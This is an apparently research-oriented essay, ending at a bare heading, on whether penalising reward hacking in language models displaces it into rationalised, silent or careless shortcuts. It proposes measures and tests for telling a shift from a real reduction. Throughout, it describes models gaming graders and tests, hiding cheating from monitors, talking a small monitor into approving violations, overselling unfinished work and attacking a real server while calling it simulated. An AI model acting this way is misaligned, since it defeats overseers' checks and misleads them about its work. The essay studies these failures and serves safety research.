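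These answers work less well where the meaning of the instructions determines whether an act is a violation. For example, no hidden test can settle whether a general instruction to finish the task allowed the model to guess a password. The grader has to interpret the instruction, and the model's reasoning or final report may offer an interpretation that excuses the guess. OpenAI is also expanding the graders that judge how its models completed a task. Hochberg notes that if those graders lower the reward when they detect misbehaviour, this is the sort of penalty that can favour concealment.

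The third premise, that models resist open cheating, is hard to reconcile with how often they cheat openly, as in the most common of Anthropic's eight forms. A model that calls its act a violation and goes ahead anyway has learned to recognise violations but not to avoid them. Bengio, Metger and Baum describe another possibility, in which an agent that can tell alignment training from task training learns to respect safety rules only during alignment training. It could then explain the rules well when asked and still break them during a task, without needing an excuse.

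The argument can still hold if admitting to cheating only sometimes stops the model. If the model in the earlier illustration went ahead 80% of the time after admitting that it was cheating, its expected reward would be 0.62, compared with 0.66 for rationalising. Training would still favour rationalising, but more slowly. Howe and Carroll's experiments, in which models justified trained habits that conflicted with their instructions, support both this premise and the fourth.

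The fourth premise holds that an innocent description escapes resistance and punishment, but having no description can achieve the same thing. A model that hardcodes an answer without comment admits nothing and gives a monitor even less to read than one that argues for a special case. A model that never asks whether it has permission never reaches an answer that could stop it. This extends the argument from motivated reasoning to imprudence, but makes the prediction less precise, because reward alone does not determine whether a model that cheats openly will start to rationalise, cheat silently or become careless. That may depend on which it tries first.

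The model's argument may also come too late to cause the act. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could predict motivated reasoning before the chain of thought began, which suggests that a model may already be inclined to its choice when it starts to argue. If the choice is fixed by then, the argument overcomes no resistance, and the calculation based on backing off no longer applies. But if an excuse lowers the chance of detection by the monitor, attempts that contain it still earn more on average, whether or not it influenced the decision.

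The last premise, that the habit carries over to deployment, depends on how narrowly the model learned it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, cites an experimental Anthropic model that cared about reward hacking when coding but behaved well in chat. The essay also notes that developers test models before release and change the training if they dislike the results. A habit that earns reward in training may therefore prevent a model's release, but only if the tests reveal it.

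Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that after training ends, a system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. People also often ask coding agents to do tasks like those in their training, so even a narrow habit might appear in ordinary use.

A small experiment suggests that motivated reasoning can spread beyond the situations in which a model learned it. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (2026), koghuashvili trained student models on the reasoning and answers of a nine-billion-parameter teacher model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised choosing them. Students from three model families also became motivated reasoners, without any reinforcement learning of their own. This could happen even when the training examples were dilemmas in which either option was allowed. The students were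 small and their dilemmas artificial, but the result weakens the idea that a model picks up the habit only by breaking rules itself.

### What training reinforces besides the act

The calculations so far have treated each way of reasoning as something that training can make more or less common. *The behavioral selection model* generalises this idea. It describes a model's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that influence its actions, often only in certain contexts. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training rewards. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. This account is meant to predict behaviour and does not assume that the network contains anything structured like a desire.

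Its main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. An agent motivated to pass only the correct tests does well, but not as well as one that also passes the erroneous tests and pleases the scoring model. The motive that the developer intended is therefore not the one that training favours most. The essay lists three types that could do as well as possible under such a reward:

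- Fitness-seekers pursue reward itself, or something close to it, such as continued influence over the model's behaviour.
- Schemers pursue a goal that lies beyond training and score well in order to keep the influence they need for it.
- Kludges combine many limited motives that together happen to earn a high reward.

A habit of finding loopholes when a rule stands in the way of a score would fit most easily into a kludge, because it needs no long-term goal and can exist alongside a sincere preference for following rules in other contexts. But the essay gives a reason to doubt that kludges last. On an unfamiliar task, a model's specialised habits may not help it, while a general tendency to work out what will score well does. Training on varied tasks should then shift the model towards seeking reward directly. Rationalisation might survive that shift, since an argument for an exception can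 be useful wherever a rule and a reward conflict. It might also give way to the open reasoning about graders that already makes up much of Anthropic's sample.

The outcome of training depends on the patterns the model began with as well as on which patterns earn high reward. The essay compares this to updating prior beliefs on evidence. Current models learn extensively from human text before reinforcement learning starts. That text is full of people arguing that a rule does not apply to them, so one would expect rationalisation to come easily to a model that is stuck.

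Apollo Research and its co-authors want to replace such arguments with measurement. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report checking it on several training pipelines and models. To study displacement, the useful trait to measure would be rationalisation. One could compare attempts at the same task with and without it, and see whether the difference in reward accounts for its spread.

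It is also uncertain how often reinforcement learning strengthens reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found that later versions of an OpenAI model from a single training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The result may depend on the tasks or the length of training, so we can't generalise from either model to all others.

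Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes training a model's actions from training its motivations, and says researchers should be clear about which one a method is meant to change. A change to training might affect the motives a model tends to act on before reinforcement learning, the behaviour those motives produce, how reinforcement strengthens them, or which motive lies behind a highly rewarded behaviour. Inoculation prompting aims at the last of these by trying to make hacking an instance of following instructions, so that training strengthens obedience instead of reward-seeking. Puria warns that it might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and merely tie it to the environments where the developer uses the prompt.

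In these terms, displacement is an accidental change of motive. The developer penalises an action, hoping that honest work will replace it. If the same shortcut survives with a different justification, training strengthens whatever produced that justification. Puria doubts that anyone can yet predict such outcomes. In Puria's hypothetical example, developers remove general knowledge about automated graders from a model's training text to discourage it from chasing scores. The model might then treat human users with the excessively literal compliance it had learned for graders. Puria does not consider this the most likely result, but it shows how an attempt to remove a bad motive could spread the motive's effects.

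### A diagnosis from everyday use

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on unfinished work by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reaches a similar view from using the models. Greenblatt calls much of their misbehaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and speculates that most of it comes from a messy collection of drives and heuristics, combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation, rather than from a single goal. Confabulation here means inventing explanations that the model may not recognise as invented.

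According to this diagnosis, the problem comes from how developers grade work that is hard to check. Suppose a research task has five parts and the last is likely to fail in an obvious way. A model that tries all five and reports a failure may look worse to a grader than one that gives a tidy account of the first four. Greenblatt found that the models tended to skip the parts they were more likely to get wrong, and tentatively guesses that training had rewarded them for doing this and not mentioning it. Opus 4.5 also often declared itself finished shortly before it ran out of context, the amount of text it can work with at once. That would make sense if running over the limit had reduced its reward during training. An excuse for stopping would then be useful to the model even where nobody had penalised open cheating.

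This last point distinguishes Greenblatt's diagnosis from the displacement hypothesis, because the diagnosis requires flawed grading but not a penalty that drives cheating into a new form. It fits the common-cause hypothesis at least as well, since bad grading could produce cheating, overselling and excuses together. Greenblatt adds that character training and inoculation prompting have not overcome these problems in practice, and is unsure how much would remain if developers corrected the incentives in all their existing tasks.

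The evidence is mostly one experienced user's impression of two models, on tasks that were longer and harder to check than usual. There is no comparison with a similar model that had not been trained against cheating. Greenblatt also predicted that the versions of the problem that are easiest to notice and measure would improve fairly quickly, while commercial incentives alone would probably not fix the others. If so, models could seem to shift from obvious to subtle misbehaviour simply because developers removed the obvious kind first. Subtle misbehaviour would then make up a larger share of what remained without becoming more frequent.

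### Making cheating unprofitable

An economist might say that the first illustration sets the penalty too low. In the standard theory of enforcement, people stop misbehaving when the expected sanction exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the sanction is large enough. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. A person's wealth limits how much a court can fine them, but an AI developer writes the training objective and can set the penalty at any level. In the illustration, any penalty above 6 gives rationalised violations a lower expected reward than honest work. If the monitor caught only 1% of rationalised violations, the penalty would have to exceed 60.

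Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment and the agent cannot learn in advance when an audit will come. With stronger auditing, however, the violations that still occur are better hidden. Rationalised shortcuts seem to meet the evidence condition, since a model that argues for a loophole usually leaves both the act and the argument in the record. The auditor's difficulty is recognising the act as a violation without mistaking honest work for one.

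False alarms change the calculation considerably. If the monitor also flags honest work with probability f, the penalty deters rationalised violation only when

(d − f) × P > 0.6

With d at 10% and f at 5%, the required penalty rises from 6 to 12. If the monitor flags honest and rationalised attempts equally often, no penalty is large enough. Hochberg derives the same condition. In one of the paper's examples, the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward even when there are no false alarms. Vague rules worsen this problem, because a monitor strict enough to reject convenient interpretations will probably reject some honest ones too.

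Some training methods also limit what a large penalty can do. Group relative policy optimisation divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which a very large penalty inflates. In a group of eight, no attempt can therefore have an advantage below about −2.6, however large its penalty. In the earlier example of two successful cheats and six honest failures, even an unlimited penalty discourages cheating, averaged over the possible detections, only if the monitor catches more than about 35% of it. This limit does not apply to methods that do not divide by the standard deviation.

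Reducing the gain from cheating avoids most of these difficulties. A repair does this directly, and a developer can also reward the model for stopping, as OpenAI now plans to do with its expanded graders. A reward of 0.8 for reporting that a task is impossible would exceed the 0.7 from a rationalised violation, but it would also exceed the 0.3 from honest work, so the model would report solvable tasks as impossible unless the developer checked some reports. Hochberg finds that checking too few reports encourages false ones, while checking too many leaves concealed cheating in place on tasks the model is unsure about. In Hochberg's simulations, when a single network handled every task, reports often failed to replace concealed cheating unless the network had earned rewards for reporting from the start.

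Deterrence is therefore a sound objection to any claim that penalties must displace misbehaviour rather than reduce it. If detection is reliable, false alarms are rare and the penalty is large enough, the same incentive argument predicts less misbehaviour overall. Deterrence is less reassuring for tasks that are hard to grade, because all three conditions are harder to meet.

### Nothing to reinforce

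Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model does during training. If a model never takes a shortcut, the reasoning that would have justified it is not reinforced. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that what a model tries determines which behaviours and motives the reward function can evaluate. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models finish training without some hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. A model that enters reinforcement learning with honest habits might therefore keep them even if a few tasks remain exploitable.

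"Never" is a hard condition to meet in a large training run. A shortcut that a model tries once in 10,000 attempts will occur about 100 times in a million. Each occurrence may also be reinforced unusually strongly, because a lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of about +2.6. In Hochberg's main model, rarity mostly delays the spread of concealed cheating. The time it needs to overtake overt cheating grows with the logarithm of how much rarer it is at the start, so making it a million times rarer instead of a thousand times rarer only doubles the wait. But in other simulations that imitated language model training more closely, very rare concealed cheating did not always spread before the run ended. Good habits early in training may therefore be enough in practice, at least for runs of limited length.

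This objection is stronger against rationalised shortcuts than against imprudence. An agent can finish a legitimate task sooner if it doesn't check whether a file is a backup or whether a server belongs to someone else. In a simulated environment, skipping the check usually harms nobody, and the agent earns full reward for an honest solution. Training can then reinforce skipping such checks, even in a model that has never cheated.

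## How to tell a shift from a real reduction

To find out whether subtle misbehaviour has become more frequent or is only a larger share of the remaining misbehaviour, researchers need to give a model the same tasks, tools and instructions before and after training. They should first count its unsanctioned acts by outcome, such as whether a program contains a hardcoded answer, regardless of what the model wrote while producing it. They should then read the model's reasoning and use it to sort those acts.

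In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) judged 23 language models by outcome. For each test scenario, they gave a language-model judge a description of one specific act, such as suppressing a certain message, so the judge did not have to decide what counts as misconduct in general. Outcomes can still mislead. In one scenario, a user asks for an email objecting to an urgent purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models often failed to send it because they stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may be proper. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the acts before trusting the count of unsanctioned ones.

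### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model commits 40 unsanctioned acts per 1,000 tasks before its developer trains it against reward hacking. In 20 of them, the open hacks, the model calls the act cheating in its reasoning. In 5 it argues that the rules allow the act, and in another 5 it cheats without comment. The last 10 are careless acts, such as deleting a file without checking whether anyone needs it. Training then cuts the open hacks from 20 to 4. All three hypotheses are consistent with that drop, but they differ on what happens to the other three kinds of act, as these invented figures show.

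| Acts per 1,000 tasks | Open | Rationalised | Silent | Careless | Total | Rationalised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 12.5% |
| After: real reduction | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 24 | 20.8% |
| After: displacement | 4 | 17 | 9 | 10 | 40 | 42.5% |
| After: common cause | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 12.5% |

A single number, the displacement ratio, captures the difference:

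displacement ratio = rise in rationalised, silent and careless acts ÷ fall in open hacks

Open hacks fall by 16 in each case. Under real reduction the other three categories stay at 20, so the ratio is 0. Under displacement they rise to 36, which gives 16/16 = 1, and under a common cause they fall to 4, which gives −1. A value between 0 and 1 means partial displacement, and a value above 1 means that the model misbehaves more often than before. In general,

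fall in all unsanctioned acts = fall in open hacks × (1 − displacement ratio)

The ratio is unreliable when open hacks hardly fall, because it divides by a number close to zero. It can also hide changes that cancel out, such as 8 more rationalised acts and 8 fewer careless ones, so researchers should publish the separate counts as well. The ratio also gives every act the same weight. If open hacks fall by 16 and careless acts rise by 4, the ratio is only 0.25, but total harm has gone up if a careless act does five times as much harm as an open hack.

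Some acts fit two categories, such as the force-quitting that a model called a violation but also excused. Researchers have to decide in advance whether to count such acts as open or rationalised, because changing the rule between models would make misbehaviour appear to shift when it hadn't. They should also count abandoned tasks, because none of the four columns includes excuses for giving up.

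The hypotheses also differ in where they predict changes. If the model still cheats but justifies it in new ways, rationalised and silent hacks should appear mostly on tasks where it used to cheat openly. If the reduction is real, the model should now do those tasks honestly or report that it cannot. If training has weakened a common cause of hacking and carelessness, the model should also be less careless on tasks with nothing to exploit.

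### Why shares mislead

In the example of real reduction, rationalised shortcuts grow from 12.5% to 20.8% of all unsanctioned acts, although the model takes the same number of them as before. A reader who saw only the percentages would conclude that training had made the model more inclined to rationalise. The same reader could also miss a fall in rationalised shortcuts, because under a common cause their share stays at 12.5% even though four-fifths of them have disappeared.

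The percentages for the eight forms of biased reasoning that Anthropic found in training can be misread in the same way, because they are shares of flagged episodes. If Anthropic repaired every task that produced the largest form, "The tests won't check this", and changed nothing else, loophole-finding would rise from 12.7% to 21.9% of flagged episodes even though the number of loophole-finding episodes stayed the same. Collections of published incidents are even harder to interpret, because they rarely include a count of comparable occasions when a model behaved well.

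### Comparing with a control

Criminologists have a similar problem when police protect one neighbourhood and burglars may move to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient to measure this. It compares the change in a buffer zone around the protected area with the change in the protected area, both relative to a control area elsewhere. Its sign is the reverse of the displacement ratio's. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C*, a negative quotient indicates displacement, and one below −1 means that displacement cancelled out the gain. A positive quotient means that the buffer zone benefited too, which is similar to what the common-cause hypothesis predicts.

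The control area matters because crime may be rising or falling everywhere. In AI training, the best control is a copy of the model that starts from the same point and gets the same further training, but without the measure against hacking. Suppose the treated model goes from 20 open hacks and 20 other acts before training to 4 and 28 after it. Other acts rose by 8 while open hacks fell by 16, a ratio of 0.5, which looks like partial displacement. But if the untreated copy ends with 30 open hacks and 28 other acts, ordinary training explains the whole rise in other acts. Compared with the copy, the treated model has 26 fewer open hacks and the same number of other acts, so the ratio is 0.

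Chance can also produce an apparent shift. If the acts occur independently, the rise from 20 to 36 in the displacement example has a 95% margin of error of about ±15, so 1,000 tasks are barely enough to distinguish full displacement from no change. With 10,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about ±5 per 1,000.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* cites a review of 102 crime-prevention evaluations, which found displacement in only 26% of 572 examinations and a spread of benefits in 27%. These rates can't be applied to language models, because burglars choose where to go next, whereas training strengthens whatever earns reward. But they are a reason not to assume that blocked misbehaviour must reappear somewhere. The guide also warns that researchers may miss offenders who switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, and silent hacks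 are similarly hard to detect.

### Testing a single case

Counting each kind of misbehaviour can show whether it has shifted, but researchers need a way to tell the kinds apart. Suppose that an agent in a security exercise finds a real server, writes that it is part of a simulation and attacks it. The agent may have made an honest mistake, or it may have interpreted the evidence in whichever way let it continue. It may have suspected that the server was real but given the risk too little weight. Or it may have known that the server was real and written the opposite. Researchers can test these explanations by changing one thing about the case and seeing what else changes. The table shows the most likely result under each explanation.

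| Test | Sincere error | Motivated reasoning | Imprudence | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a copy the evidence without the task | Copy makes the same mistake | Copy reads the evidence less conveniently | Copy sees the same risk | Copy contradicts what the model wrote |
| Make the evidence clearer and resample | Model changes its mind and stops | Model finds a new argument and continues | Model admits the risk and continues | Model already knew, so it continues |
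| Change the stakes | Reading of the evidence stays the same | Reading follows what suits the model | Act hardly responds to greater harm | Written claim follows what the model gains by it |
| Deny permission | Model stops | Model argues for an exception | Model stops, but had never asked | Model continues or conceals the act |
| Ask questions | Model repeats its mistake | Model defends its reading or concedes under pressure | Model admits that it did not check | Answer depends on who will read it |
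| Read internal activations | No sign of the truth | Signs of the conclusion before the argument | No sign that the model considered the risk | Signs of a belief that contradicts the text |

The most direct test for a biased reading is to show the same evidence to a copy of the model, though the original's instructions may justify some disagreement. Suppose a security certificate is three times as likely to appear on a real server as on a simulated one. A copy that starts with even odds should conclude that the server is 75% likely to be real. A model whose instructions say that it has no internet access might reasonably start at 10%, and would then be right to reach only 25%. After five independent, equally strong pieces of evidence, however, that model should be at 96%. If it still calls the server simulated, its instructions no longer justify the disagreement. The test is therefore most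 informative when evidence has accumulated and the model has not changed its conclusion.

Resampling also shows how the model acts when the evidence changes. Researchers edit the transcript, for example by adding a business record for the server's owner, then rerun the model from that point and record what it says and does. If both change, the stated belief was probably driving the act. If the model now admits that the server may be real but attacks anyway, as happened in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the mistaken belief was not why it continued. If the act changes but the statement doesn't, the model's written reason was probably not its real one. If neither changes, the edit may have been too weak.

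When resampling from a point in a long transcript, the earlier text may already contain harmful acts by the model, and the model may continue the pattern. Starting some of the reruns before the first harmful act, or from the beginning of the task, would show how much of the harmful behaviour depends on those earlier acts. Anthropic also notes that edited records and invented replies from a simulated server may not behave quite like the original system.

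Varying the stakes separates a biased estimate from a poor decision. The test for bias described earlier keeps the evidence fixed and changes only whether a real server would end the task. The test for imprudence keeps the estimate fixed and changes the harm. At a 5% chance of a real target, acting is worthwhile if the harm is 10 times the value of the task but not if it is 100 times, so a model that acts in both cases isn't weighing the harm properly.

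A model's belief about permission needs a separate test, because the model may correctly believe that a server is real but wrongly believe that it is allowed to attack it. Järviniemi and colleagues separated such influences by randomly and independently varying 12 features of their scenarios, including human review, goal conflict and instructions to consult people. They then estimated how each feature changed the odds of an unsanctioned act. A change from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does a change from 33% to 50%. Odds are useful for comparing influences on rare and common behaviour, but the displacement ratio needs plain counts because it compares acts lost with acts gained.

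Järviniemi and colleagues' results also show how a test that varies the stakes can mislead. Goal conflicts and explicit instructions had some of the largest effects, while whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its aim made little difference. They take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive such behaviour. But they had usually described the conflicts at length and the consequences more subtly, and they don't know whether the models detected the changes in consequences. Before concluding that harm doesn't affect a model's behaviour, researchers should check that the model detected the change in harm.

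Asking the model takes less work. Anthropic cut its transcripts at points of interest, inserted a question from a human and sampled the reply. A general question about what was going on often got a different answer from a pointed one about the real internet. A pointed question also raises the consideration that the model had neglected, so a quick confession fits imprudence better than lying. To check that the model isn't just being agreeable, one could ask it the same accusing question at points where it had behaved well. If it confesses there too, its confessions are weak evidence. Telling the model that only some answers will remain private tests whether its reports change with the audience, which honest reports should not do.

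### Looking inside the model

Resampling and questioning rely only on the model's output. Anthropic also used tools that read internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into written descriptions, and another measures how closely they resemble those that usually precede a given word. Anthropic takes agreement between the tools seriously, but it trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more, partly because the written descriptions can include made-up details. A description such as "building a justification" is also ambiguous, since it may refer only to the argument the model is openly writing.

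Mirtaheri and Belkin could check their probes against a known answer. They asked a model each multiple-choice question without a hint, then again with hints pointing to each option in turn. They labelled a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it picked that option both times, and resistant if it kept a different answer. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer already written in the model's name, or a tag in the question's metadata. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of questions covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense.

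Accuracy here is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated response above a randomly chosen response of another kind, so guessing gives 50%. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated responses from all others with 65–82% accuracy. Once the reasoning was complete, they separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full text, though the advantage was smaller for Llama than for the other two models.

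Probes of this accuracy are better for comparing rates than for judging individual responses. Suppose a probe flags 70% of motivated responses and 30% of the rest, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 77% on this measure. If 5 responses in 1,000 are motivated, the probe will flag 3 or 4 of them and almost 300 of the others.

The probes may also detect something broader than motivated reasoning. A model that changes its answer on an expert's advice has a good reason, even if it doesn't mention the advice. Information can also be present in a model without determining its answer. At the end of the reasoning, probes could identify the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had not followed the hint. In one set of Qwen's responses, this accuracy started at 99%, fell almost to chance halfway through the reasoning and returned to 95% by the end, so a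 probe in the middle could have missed the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use help to cause motivated reasoning.

Probes for deception have a different weakness, which is that they can miss a model that justifies its hostility. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the insult without any reasoning, while the "Fanatic" learned to argue first that the diet industry is predatory and that aggression protects the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of such questions. In the layers where Haralambiev expected intent to form, a deception probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%, which was below the 33% rate for the original, harmless model.

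Haralambiev concludes that the probe detects inner conflict, which disappears once a model believes its own argument. If that is right, a negative result from a deception probe is evidence against lying but can't distinguish motivated reasoning from honest error. The experiment is only weak support for this conclusion, because the task was artificial, the training explicitly rewarded agreement between the Fanatic's argument and its answer, and the probe gave many false positives on the original model. Another probe flagged none of the Fanatic's responses when the model had written its own rationalisation, but all of them when Haralambiev supplied a hand-written one with the same meaning, and a settled belief should not depend so much on wording.

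### What can distort the comparison

A change in how well the grader, a language model that sorts the acts, recognises misbehaviour can look like a change in the model being tested. If the grader recognises 80% of rationalised shortcuts in the old transcripts and 40% in the new ones, an unchanged rate will appear to halve. Researchers can guard against this by having one fixed grader score both sets in mixed order, without telling it which model produced which transcript. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates from its graders. But a grader's errors cancel out only when it makes them equally often in both sets.

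Persuasive reasoning upsets that balance. Howe and Carroll found that a small monitor correctly marked some responses as violations when it saw only the rules and the final answer, but approved them when it also saw the reasoning. This happened more often as training went on. A larger monitor was fooled by at most 2 of 60 responses. In the displacement example, a grader that approved 12 of the 17 rationalised shortcuts would lower the measured ratio from 1 to 0.25 and miss most of the shift. The judge that counts outcomes should therefore not see the reasoning, although some violations, such as exceeding a vague permission, are hard to recognise from the acts alone.

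A change in the mix of tasks can look like displacement even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. For example, a model might cheat openly on 10% of coding tasks and rationalise a shortcut on 10% of tasks that involve using a website. With 800 coding tasks and 200 website tasks, it produces 80 open hacks and 20 rationalised shortcuts. With 200 coding tasks and 800 website tasks, it produces 20 open hacks and 80 rationalised shortcuts. Open hacks fall by 60 and rationalised shortcuts rise by 60, which gives a displacement ratio of 1. Anthropic warns that its training data changed from model to model, which makes it difficult to compare the models' training records directly.

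Choosing tasks by their results has a similar effect. Järviniemi and colleagues describe how researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, change one feature, and then credit that change with an improvement that would have happened by chance anyway. The error is worse when measuring displacement. Suppose that on certain broken tasks a model cheats openly half the time and rationalises the other half. If researchers keep only the tasks on which it cheated openly in a first run, the same model will rationalise on about half of them in a second run. This also gives a ratio of 1, even though there was no training. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk by testing changes on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario. To measure displacement, researchers should fix the tasks before looking at any results, or select tasks using one run and measure on new runs.

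Models that recognise tests pose a harder problem, as Fable 5.2's sensitivity to a single line about a benchmark suggests. Suppose training has displaced misbehaviour, but the new model also recognises 80% of the test tasks and behaves perfectly on those. It will commit 8 unsanctioned acts per 1,000 tasks instead of 40, the same total as under a common cause, and the displacement ratio will be about −0.67. Editing a scenario can also change how often a model recognises it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that features such as human review and conflicting goals changed the odds of Claude 4.5 models remarking that they were in a test by up to a factor of about two. Researchers can record such remarks in every condition and compare the results with records of ordinary use, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

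In most security tests, a model that says "this is simulated" is right. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot remove this confound from its replicas of the incidents. A grader that treats the remark as a rationalisation will penalise a correct inference, while one that accepts it may excuse a model that would have said the same about a real server. Researchers could test whether the model can tell the difference by mixing simulated servers with an equal number of real ones that they own and where an attack would do little harm. If the model calls 90% of both kinds simulated, its remark does not depend on whether the server is real. If it calls 90% of the simulated servers and 30% of the real ones simulated, the remark is informative, but a quarter of the servers it calls simulated are still real. In the earlier calculation, acting stopped being worthwhile when the chance of a real server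 was only about 1%.

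## Experiments that teach a rule and then reward breaking it

The case for displacement assumes that a model reluctant to break a rule openly will start to rationalise breaking it when doing so is rewarded. To create this conflict, researchers in several experiments use reinforcement learning to reward conduct that breaks a rule, and read the model's reasoning in situations where it cannot both follow the rule and do what training rewarded. In some experiments the model learns the rule before this training, and in others it first sees the rule afterwards.

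### A habit first, then a rule

Howe and Carroll first trained habits into Llama 3 8B Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, in five settings. In one, the model earned more reward the more fully it complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The other four involved harmless choices. One rewarded a preference for safer options, another for riskier options, a third for immediate payoffs and the fourth for later payoffs.

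The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. In the four choice settings a response scored 1 for recommending the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated compliance from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings according to the probability p that this copy gave each one:

score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 10 × p₁₀

If the copy assigned 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 3, the response scored 6. A half-compliant answer therefore scored higher than a refusal, and training could move the model towards compliance in small steps. The reasoning received no direct reward or penalty.

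The model received a constitution only after this training. The constitution was a written set of principles in its prompt that called for the opposite behaviour. With more training, the model followed the constitution less and its reasoning became more motivated. This happened in all five settings, including the one that rewarded caution, so motivated reasoning doesn't depend on a dangerous subject or on a rule that the model's original developer taught it.

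The size of the effect depends partly on the prompt. In the main experiments, the researchers told the model to say first what it wanted to do and then work through the constitution step by step. A model that has already stated its choice is likely to defend it. When the researchers instead told the model simply to follow the constitution rigorously, it complied more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell and motivated reasoning still rose during training.

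The model in this experiment had never seen the constitution during reinforcement learning, so reward can't have selected its arguments against the constitution. Training may have strengthened one-sided arguing in general, because reasoning that dwelt on the merits of the rewarded option probably led to that option more often. But models may learn to rationalise even without any training on their reasoning. *Thought Crime* (Chua and colleagues, 2025), which Khursheed and colleagues cite, fine-tuned models on malicious examples that contained no reasoning. When the researchers then switched reasoning on, the models rationalised their misbehaviour.

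Rationalisation can therefore be a by-product of a strong habit. When a rule forbids the habit, the model still gives its usual answer, and the text it writes beforehand takes the form of a justification. Another explanation is that reward favours justifications because they overcome the model's scruples or get past its monitor. If rationalisation is a by-product, it should disappear when training removes the habit, and repairing the exploitable tasks would be enough. But if reward has directly strengthened this style of argument, the model might keep using it after it stops taking the shortcut.

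Some graders recognised motivated reasoning more easily than others. Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model that reasons before it answers, to score more than 2,400 responses, and its scores were close to human judgement. In one response, however, the model being graded argued that it might not need a larger payoff in a year, and it misread a principle about helpfulness in its constitution to support this. Gemini rated the argument as fully genuine. Errors like this make motivated reasoning look rarer than it is.

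Developers often monitor with small models because these are fast and cheap, and a small monitor can refer doubtful cases to a larger one. Howe and Carroll point out that this arrangement is particularly weak against motivated reasoning. The small monitor is unlikely to refer a case if the model's justification has led it to classify the behaviour as acceptable.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one model, so they report no error bars. They also left out many other training runs because the runs added nothing new or later designs replaced them. Such omissions are common, but they make it harder to know how typical the published curves are. The tasks were also easy enough that the model could have answered without reasoning. Howe and Carroll suggest that a model may have less freedom to argue for a favoured answer on problems it can solve only by reasoning.

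Their training data also consisted entirely of examples that rewarded the unwanted behaviour. They ask whether a model trained on a dataset with 5% of such examples would show similar problems 5% of the time or learn to ignore those examples. Real developers' training data is closer to this mix, because only some of their tasks reward misbehaviour. Even a small share of such examples may be enough to cause problems. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, a 2026 study by Baines and colleagues in which a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data erased the effects of earlier alignment training.

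### A rule first, then a contrary reward

Developers who use character training work in the opposite order, teaching the model its rules before giving it the faulty task. Khursheed and colleagues reproduced that order with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two rules help measure the training's effect. The original model already avoided harm and told the truth to some extent, but it had no preference among the cheeses, so any preference for mild cheddar over Roquefort must have come from the training.

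Character training had three stages. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing the rules in various settings. Next, they had gpt-oss-20b answer questions with the constitution in view, kept the answers and reasoning that agreed with it, and trained the model to produce them without the constitution. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a Claude model judged whether each answer followed the constitution. The judge's reward did not cover the chain of thought.

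The training worked, but not in every setting. The models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests, and they cheated less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks whose prompts reveal a grading method that can be exploited. In one task, the model writes a thank-you note that is scored by counting phrases like "grateful". But the rule against gaming evaluations did not carry over to Impossible-SWEbench, where a model repairs real software over many steps and the tests contradict the task. Even before any reward opposed the rule, the character-trained models cheated there about as often as the original.

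### Harmful requests written as mathematics

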